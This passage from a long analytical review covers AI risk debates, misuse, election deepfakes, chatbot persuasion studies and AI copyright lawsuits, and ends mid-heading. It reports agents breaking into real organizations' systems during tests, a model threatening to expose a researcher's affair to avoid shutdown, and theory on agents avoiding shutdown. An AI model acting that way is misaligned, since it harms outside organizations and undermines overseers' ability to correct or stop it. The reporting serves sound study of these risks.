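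Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the more familiar argument that the problem is real but not close. It accepts that building generally intelligent AI would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on misalignment. But it considers such AI far off, concludes that there is "still plenty of time", and recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. Work on the misalignment of today's models would continue, and might help with the larger problem later.

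Much of Brookings's evidence is now out of date. In July 2025 it found no sign that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, but that doesn't rule out other approaches. Brookings's reasoning would still hold if the danger really were far off. Even then, it would support the conclusion that the risk isn't urgent rather than that it's small, and Brookings doesn't claim that it's small.

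### Who sets the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the team behind *AI 2027* at the AI Futures Project, argues that the two look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. To adopt prediction software, a hospital had to hold long meetings, make an official decision and train its staff, but doctors started asking ChatGPT questions without waiting for their hospitals. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which many of the doctors who used AI used it for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

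What happens inside AI companies matters more to this dispute than how doctors use chatbots. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day training ends, without persuading a regulator or customer. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research fits this prediction. It shows that Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply weakly where more capable AI is developed, though it doesn't show that the research will soon run without people. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

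The second dispute is over control. The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring will work on AI of roughly human ability, and values them because they give people more time. It compares relying on them once AI is more capable to relying on good passwords to defend against a foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies use good passwords, but they also check whether their own staff are working for the enemy. If the AI systems on both sides of a conflict had goals of their own, giving the defenders a stronger system would not help.

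Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, which they define as one that further research might show to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements ruled it out. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project doubts that the two cases differ so sharply, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and a quarter put it above 40%. The Project also recalls that in early March 2020, some commentators thought a COVID pandemic depended on too many unproven assumptions to be worth worrying about.

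One pandemic doesn't prove that people should act on every alarming extrapolation. But the asteroid is a poor example for anyone who wants to set speculative risks aside, because astronomers responded to a 2% chance of an impact by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal of AI policy.

The AI Futures Project also asks what people should do if the crisis is 25, 50, 100 or 200 years away. It lists problems that earlier action would have made easier, including antibiotic resistance, climate change and expensive housing. It accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, so early effort is worth less. The examples are a reasonable answer to the idea that future people will always be better able to act, but the lower value of early effort favors cheap precautions over expensive ones.

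### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the two groups listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay in Asterisk. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

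Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that AI will be manageable rests partly on a prediction about how strong AGI would develop. They doubt that a laboratory could produce it by scaling language models, because they think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would take time. They don't claim that every AI would be manageable, however quickly it arrived.

The groups agree about safety more than their public argument suggests. Kapoor and colleagues write that alignment is unsolved, that tests often fail to detect misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let today's AI control critical systems by itself, and they think a secret burst of rapid improvement could be catastrophic. The groups disagree about what happens as AI becomes superhuman. *AI 2027* predicts that other forms of control will then fail, leaving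 alignment as the only real protection.

### Misuse with today's abilities

Some dangers don't require strong AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* notes that a system that helps researchers analyze biological data may also make harmful experiments easier, and that a system that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the job market but rejected their view of safety for reasons like these. Their reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), concedes that an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company or satisfy a regulator before using AI to cause harm. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse, and the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

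In biology, they argue that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments can make these harder to get however AI develops, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The best test of whether AI supplies that skill is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks modeled on work with viruses. About half could use leading chatbots from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

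The groups did not differ significantly on the primary outcome. About 5% of the chatbot group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

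The trial supports the view that hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025. But only a handful of people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a useful amount of help from AI. It also didn't test trained biologists, who have less to learn at the bench and might benefit from AI in other ways. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so even if progress stopped tomorrow, the danger from existing models would be uncertain.

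On cyber attack, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. The tools were free to everyone, and defenders used them well. Before that, though, fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites on the early internet. Kapoor and Narayanan expect trouble again for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have little capacity to defend themselves. A slowdown at the frontier would not keep existing abilities away from attackers, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, but it would give defenders time to repair their systems before the next improvement.

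Most such attacks would be far from existential. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes how a limited cyber incident could spread through connected infrastructure and, at a tense moment, lead governments to misread the situation and escalate. Even a pandemic or war caused by misuse could be catastrophic without being existential. Misuse is therefore a stronger reason to expect catastrophe than extinction, whatever the pace of progress.

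### Agents that got out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real organizations during testing. Neither company had intended the agents to attack real targets. METR investigated the OpenAI case and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

These incidents fall well short of an attempted takeover, but they show that agents available now can do unauthorized damage while pursuing a narrow goal, so this kind of harm doesn't require further progress. They also weaken one part of the normal-technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organizations to test AI on low-stakes jobs before trusting it with more, but here the tests themselves let the agents reach the outside world. Both camps in the joint essay would draw some of the same lessons, since both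 want outside auditors and controls that don't depend on the AI being well aligned.

### Losing control a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI never rebels and no single advance is transformative. Businesses, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more and more of what people do, each institution has good reasons to use it, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. Nobody has to intend this result, and an institution that refuses to use AI may lose to a competitor that uses it.

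*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this as a chain of events. AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, it pushes people out of economically viable jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to live. The remedies are mostly social, such as managing how AI enters the economy and ensuring people's needs are met, because removing one faulty AI system would not break the chain. Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, this pathway makes step 3 harder to defend, because a slow route to powerful AI could still end in catastrophe.

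Gradual disempowerment needs no breakthrough, but it probably does need many more years of improvement in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. If AI stopped improving now, existing tools would still spread, and many people would lose their jobs to them. It is much less clear that these tools could make people unnecessary, since OpenAI's agents still fail at about two-thirds of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Slower progress would postpone disempowerment and give voters and governments more time to notice it, and a complete halt might prevent it.

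Narayanan and Kapoor worry about many of the same trends, including inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. If AI is normal technology, they consider these far more important than the catastrophic risks. They think these trends are extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, with its harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would go further, because industrial employers still needed workers, who could strike.

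### Doubts that apply at any speed

The philosopher David Thorstad has reasons to doubt existential risk that don't depend on how fast AI improves. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines an argument that Joe Carlsmith set out in detail. On this argument, developers will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with safe goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to deploy. Some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people and permanently disempower humanity.

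Thorstad's main objection is that the argument needs a much stronger claim than its defenders usually support. Power can be useful for achieving many goals without an agent pursuing it, since agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Even if an agent did pursue power, the result would be an existential catastrophe only if it pursued so much that humanity permanently lost control, which is a stronger claim still.

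Defenders of the argument often cite experiments in which AI learned the wrong goal. In one, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand much more of what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

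He also takes on the best-known mathematical result in this area, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. They define the power an agent has in a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward the agent gets for being in state s. V(s) is the total reward it can collect from then on if it acts as well as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might care about. Power in this sense means being well placed to achieve whatever the goal turns out to be. Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options usually give an agent more power, and that keeping options open is therefore usually the best choice.

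Suppose an AI agent can settle permanently in any one of ten states, each with its own reward, and one of those states is being switched off. If someone shuffles the rewards among the states at random, being off has a one in ten chance of getting the highest reward. In the other nine cases out of ten, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad has three replies:

- Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. The theorem is compatible with an agent that wants to stay on so that it can save the whales.
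- Designers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless ones, in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. With 90 such states and nine others, most shuffles would favor counting sheep. If a clever agent would see that the 90 states are really all the same, then counting states was never a good guide to its behavior.
- Shuffled goals say little about the goals that training produces. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would make robbery attractive, but it doesn't follow that the person came close to being a robber.

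*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, 2023) partly answers the last reply, which is the most important. It adds training to the mathematics by assuming that an agent learns some goal that fits the rewards it received in training. It shows that the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, because training did not settle the value of the new states. Thorstad cites the paper but concentrates on the original theorem. The remaining disagreement is about how far training on familiar situations determines what an AI will do in unfamiliar ones. Thorstad expects very broad training to leave little room for unexpected behavior.

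His cancer example is weak support for that, because it shows only what a chatbot said it would do. Brookings describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its work. A model can explain why blackmail is wrong and still resort to it. But blackmail in a test is very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that the published arguments don't establish that one would lead to the other. He claims only that nobody has established the risk, not that it is close to zero.

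If Thorstad's doubts are justified, they affect the estimated risk more than the pace of progress does. In the worked example, lowering the chance of catastrophe on arrival from 10% to 1% would cut the fast case's thirty-year risk to 0.9%, below the slow case's 3.5%. The doubts would not lower the estimated risks from misuse or gradual disempowerment, because neither requires an AI that seeks power.

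### Scaling and danger are separate questions

The views of Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus show that opinions about AI's progress and its danger are only loosely connected. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian that "there is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", as Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. He considers a wall unlikely, and his main worry about one in that interview was a financial crash. He is also among the most prominent scientists warning of existential risk, and is especially concerned about AI that develops the goal of preserving itself.

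Marcus has doubted for years that scaling will produce AGI, but he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023. He wrote that spring that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, and that the very wide use of unreliable systems was reason enough to worry. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shares many of Marcus's doubts about language models and has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

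## How much harm have AI-made falsehoods and fakes done?

Step 4 of the argument puts present harms first, which makes sense only if those harms are large. Deception has drawn some of the strongest warnings. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk the world faced. People have since made many fakes with AI, but there is little sign that they have changed an election result. The damage from fraud and sexual deepfakes is easier to see, because a single fake can harm someone.

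Warnings about deception often don't distinguish between the amount of false content people make, the number of people who see it, the change in what they believe, and the trust they lose in genuine evidence. One of these can be large while another is small. A network of fake accounts can publish 100,000 posts that almost nobody reads. A deepfake, which is AI-made video, sound or imagery of something a real person never did, can reach millions of viewers who all take it as a joke. A fake that fools no one can still help a politician who wants people to doubt a real recording.

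### The elections of 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case on WIRED magazine's list of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to make viewers believe something false in 39 of the 78 cases. Most of the campaigners on the list used AI to improve their own materials. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out messages he had typed.

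For the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case to make without AI. Somebody made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" out of a real video. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the US election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made content.

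The best-known AI fake of 2024 was a robocall in President Biden's voice that asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Two major falsehoods from the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, did not depend on AI to spread.

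WIRED's list and a similar one from the German Marshall Fund, which has 133 entries, include only cases that somebody noticed, so both would omit a fake that worked perfectly. *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 study of the people who make political content with AI, offers one reason why so many known cases were harmless. It found that influencers and consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because this lowers their legal and reputational risk. An anonymous account or a foreign intelligence service has much less reason to be careful.

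### The US midterms of November 2026

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-generated campaign ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026, when it covered close to 300 ads. Researchers at Wesleyan University compiled the figures by looking for AI disclaimers, following news reports and checking ads themselves. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) calls its count an underestimate because no federal rule makes campaigns disclose their use of AI. Of the 164 ads the project had found by early September, 69% had no disclaimer.

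Over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Strategists thought many of the ads were too absurd to persuade anyone. In one, several Democrats in bronze armor hid inside a Trojan horse with a banner denying that it was communism.

But election results are a poor measure of ads' effects. Supporters of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, ran an AI-made ad of Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton beat Cornyn in the Republican primary. Paxton's campaign then used deepfakes against his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, and lost. Nobody knows how either race would have gone without the ads. Since the Democrats won about as easily as many polls had predicted, a very large effect is unlikely, but a shift of half a point would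 be too small to detect.

KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* takes its headline from the finding of a Utah Valley University study. The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because a single real political ad usually changes few minds.

Foreign operations produced a lot of content but mostly struggled to find readers. CNA describes a Russian operation that used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 automated ones to spread more than 150,000 posts, aimed at American, Israeli and French elections at once. Three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. An Iranian operation got further by placing stories in news outlets that already had readers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters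 and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Most were about relations between the US and Iran rather than the midterms.

Counts of false claims don't measure AI's contribution either. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, but NewsGuard did not attribute all of them to AI in its tracker. Some covert campaigns may also be discovered only later.

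Chatbots can misinform voters without anyone intending it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a test in which chatbots' answers about who can vote, and when, where and how to do it, were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish. Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election, which limits the damage, but a voter who gets the wrong date can miss the chance to vote.

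### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how much such conversations change political opinions. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

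GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. At that rate, a model trained with 100 times the computation of the largest ones then available would gain about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

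Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's opinions. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change opinions most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The same method raised the effect of commercial models by only about 0.6 points.

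Models told to supply facts and evidence also moved opinions more, by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

The more persuasive setups were usually less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

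However, lying does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and a model that makes as many as it can may simply get more of them wrong.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

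| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

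The AI's lead over coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, while its other leads come from pooled results. The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to similar lengths and speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

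AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. The researchers asked participants for their opinions again in September 2026, about ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

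### Is demand the limit?

In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, because demand for false content limits its influence more than supply does. Most people don't look for it, and those who do can already find more than they have time to read. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay extended the argument in *Don't Panic Yet*, which stresses that it is hard to reach the right audience, to persuade people in large numbers and to gain much from targeting them individually. Kapoor and Narayanan add that people readily accept claims that fit their views, so a crude fake is enough to convince supporters, while even a polished one will rarely convince opponents.

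The persuasion experiments support the skeptics' claim about targeting but weaken their claim about opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. But the experiments tested arguments about policy, and changing someone's mind about a tax is different from convincing her that a candidate she likes has committed a crime.

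Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cost also applies less well to conversation, where AI removes most of the expense of hiring people. An editor can fake one video cheaply, and millions of people can watch it. But at the debaters' rate of £30 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £7 in wages, so a million would cost £7 million. A campaign would also first have to find thousands of debaters.

The skeptics' strongest argument is about reach. The researchers paid their participants to spend a median of 14 minutes in political conversation, and few voters would volunteer for that. If a campaign persuaded 5% of the electorate to have such a conversation, and the effect were the same as in the experiments, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points immediately and by about 0.1 points ten months later. Points on an opinion scale aren't votes, but the immediate shift could matter in a very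 close race if the conversations took place just before polling day.

Companies that run popular chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people every week, some of whom talk to the chatbots about politics. A small, repeated slant in those conversations could matter more than any campaign's chatbot, though the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Trust in real recordings

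Realistic fakes let anyone caught on a genuine recording claim it is fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan count it among the real dangers of synthetic media, despite their doubts about election deepfakes.

Evidence is mixed on whether politicians can regain support by dismissing real scandals as fake. In five survey experiments published in 2024, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno presented more than 15,000 Americans with real politicians' scandals and hypothetical denials. Calling the story fake won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but made little difference when it was a video. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so denials of real videos may work better now.

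After the 2026 midterms, the communication scholar Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA that the slow erosion of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes, citing his research on deepfakes in several countries. KPBS cites a survey in which 61% of Americans, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, worried that deepfakes had affected the election. Opinion polls like this are harder to interpret, because people can worry that fakes have fooled others and still believe the recordings they see themselves.

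Chatbots are little help in checking whether an image or recording is fake. The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, tested chatbots between February and August 2026. Abdiaziz Ahmed, who helped run the tests, reports that most could not recognize AI-made images, sound or video, even when they had made it themselves. The chatbots did, however, consistently reject election conspiracy theories.

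### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

A scammer needs to fool only one person for a few minutes, which is easier than persuading an electorate. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four scam videos in WIRED's list for this reason. A more realistic video may well help a scammer take more money directly from victims.

Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, a third more than the year before, according to the FBI. That total covers fraud of every kind, and the FBI did not estimate AI's share.

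Sexual deepfakes do harm even if nobody believes them. A student suffers when classmates pass around a fake nude image of her, even if they know it is fake. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. Like AI incident counts, these figures count reports rather than victims, and they can rise because companies look harder for such material. A European Union ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026.

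### If models stopped improving today

Fraud and sexual deepfakes would continue even if AI development were slowed or banned. The tools already exist, many of them run on an ordinary computer, and no one can recall a model that people have downloaded. These harms could grow for some years as more people learned to use the tools. Laws, faster removal of images and better checks by banks would help whether or not work on the most advanced models slowed.

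The use of AI for persuasion would probably spread as well. The experiment with Llama-3.1-8B shows that better training can turn a small, free model into a strong persuader. A pause in scaling would do little to stop political groups from trying this. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

Better models would matter more for trust in recordings. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told KPBS that by 2028 viewers would be unable to distinguish AI ads from conventional ones. If he is right, people will also be able to deny genuine videos more plausibly. Better models could also make phone and video scams more convincing, because a scammer's fake has to respond naturally to whatever the victim says. It is less clear how much they would help with honest-looking political persuasion by voice, because people can't listen as fast as a chatbot can write,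 which is 294 words a second.

Some errors might become rarer. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same training after the initial stage, the larger ones made more accurate claims, so future chatbots may give fewer voters the wrong polling date. But larger commercial models were not always more accurate. In one of the 2025 experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a higher share than for the much older GPT-3.5.

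## What has generative AI done to the owners of its training material?

Writers, musicians, photographers and publishers complain that AI developers copied their work without asking and now sell products that compete with it. US courts have not settled whether this is legal. There is good evidence of losses in website traffic and freelance work, but the largest figures cited are forecasts by groups with a stake in the outcome.

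By 29 August 2026 there were 138 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). The two main legal questions are whether a developer may copy a work to train a model, and whether a model's output breaks the law by reproducing a work or, on a more contested theory, by competing with it. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software fetches articles when a user asks a question and the model writes its answer from them. A publisher can object to retrieval even if nobody trained a model on its articles.

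### Learning or copying?

The owners' case rests on consent and payment. AI products depend on material that was expensive to produce, and hardly any of its creators agreed to this use. Some people in the industry have sympathized. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* describes a 2023 memo, quoted by lawyers for the New York Times, in which Microsoft's Brent Hecht used that phrase and predicted that millions of people would soon feel robbed.

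Developers reply that a model learns from works rather than copying them. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts, ideas or style. A novelist who has read a hundred thrillers owes their authors nothing for what she learned about suspense. If training extracts only patterns of this kind, it takes nothing the authors own.

This comparison fits much of what a model does with text, but not how developers obtain the text. They copy whole works before training starts, which a reader in a library does not do. Models also memorize some passages, so the same model can have learned from one work and copied another. A network trained on 20 tokens per parameter can't store all its training text word for word, but it can retain text that appears thousands of times, such as the chorus of a hit song.

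### Three American rulings

In the United States, the main defense is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
- the nature of the work, since fiction gets more protection than factual writing
- how much of the work the user took
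- the effect on the market for the work

Judges have applied these factors to AI training in three leading cases, with these results:

| Factor | Bartz v. Anthropic (training) | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Favors developer | Favors developer | Favors owner |
| Nature of the work | Favors owners | Favors owners | Favors developer |
| Amount taken | Favors developer | Favors developer | Favors owner |
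| Market effect | Favors developer | Favors developer, for lack of evidence | Favors owner |

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on a suit by authors against Anthropic. He called training on their books "exceedingly transformative", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). He also found it fair use for Anthropic to buy millions of print books, strip off their bindings and scan them. But he did not excuse the company for downloading over seven million books from pirate websites and keeping them in a central library. A developer who follows this ruling needs to buy only one copy of each book, and the author earns nothing if that copy is secondhand.

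Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) counts about 482,000 eligible works. The settlement comes to roughly $3,100 per work, or $2,900 after the lawyers' fees of $101.6 million, and some authors must share it with their publishers. US law lets owners of registered works claim at least $750 per work without proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, so the payment is about four times the minimum. By April, owners had claimed for 91.3% of the works, while 350 had opted out.

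The payment compensates owners for piracy and is not a fee for training. It doesn't cover what Anthropic's chatbot writes or anything the company does in future. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling in this case.

Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors over its Llama models. He was much more worried about market dilution, in which a model floods the market with competing books, even if none of them copies a sentence from the originals. The authors offered no meaningful evidence of this. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) reports that Chhabria thought they might very well have won with such evidence. His decision did not depend on that remark, so it is dicta and doesn't bind other judges.

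Alsup had rejected the same theory. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless books in very little time. Their disagreement is partly about what copyright is for. If it protects each work from copying, new works that copy nothing do no legal harm. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* describes this view as consistent with earlier appeals decisions in the region. If copyright is meant to give people a reason to write, large numbers of cheap substitutes come close to the harm it exists to prevent.

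The suit against Meta continues, and the authors now also accuse the company of uploading pirated books to other people through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (Weld, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chhabria refused to let them appeal the fair use ruling early because he wanted to send it to the appeals court with other cases in a "tidy package". AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* lists the next major hearing for 25 February 2027.

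Only the Ross case has produced an appeals ruling on fair use in AI training. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search engine using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not fair use. Ross meant its product to replace Westlaw, and it served the same purpose. Ross could have used the judges' opinions, which are free, but the headnotes were easier to use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The case now returns to Delaware for a trial on damages and the remaining issues.

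The Third Circuit distinguished Ross's product from generative AI because the product only found existing passages and wrote nothing new, which limits how much the ruling can help novelists or newspapers. The court's treatment of licenses may be more useful to them. It counted damage to a growing market for headnotes as AI training data, whereas Chhabria had refused to count lost license fees. He considered that argument circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is the question the judge has to answer. The circularity is less of a problem where the use is barely transformative, as it was in Ross.

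### Does a model contain copies?

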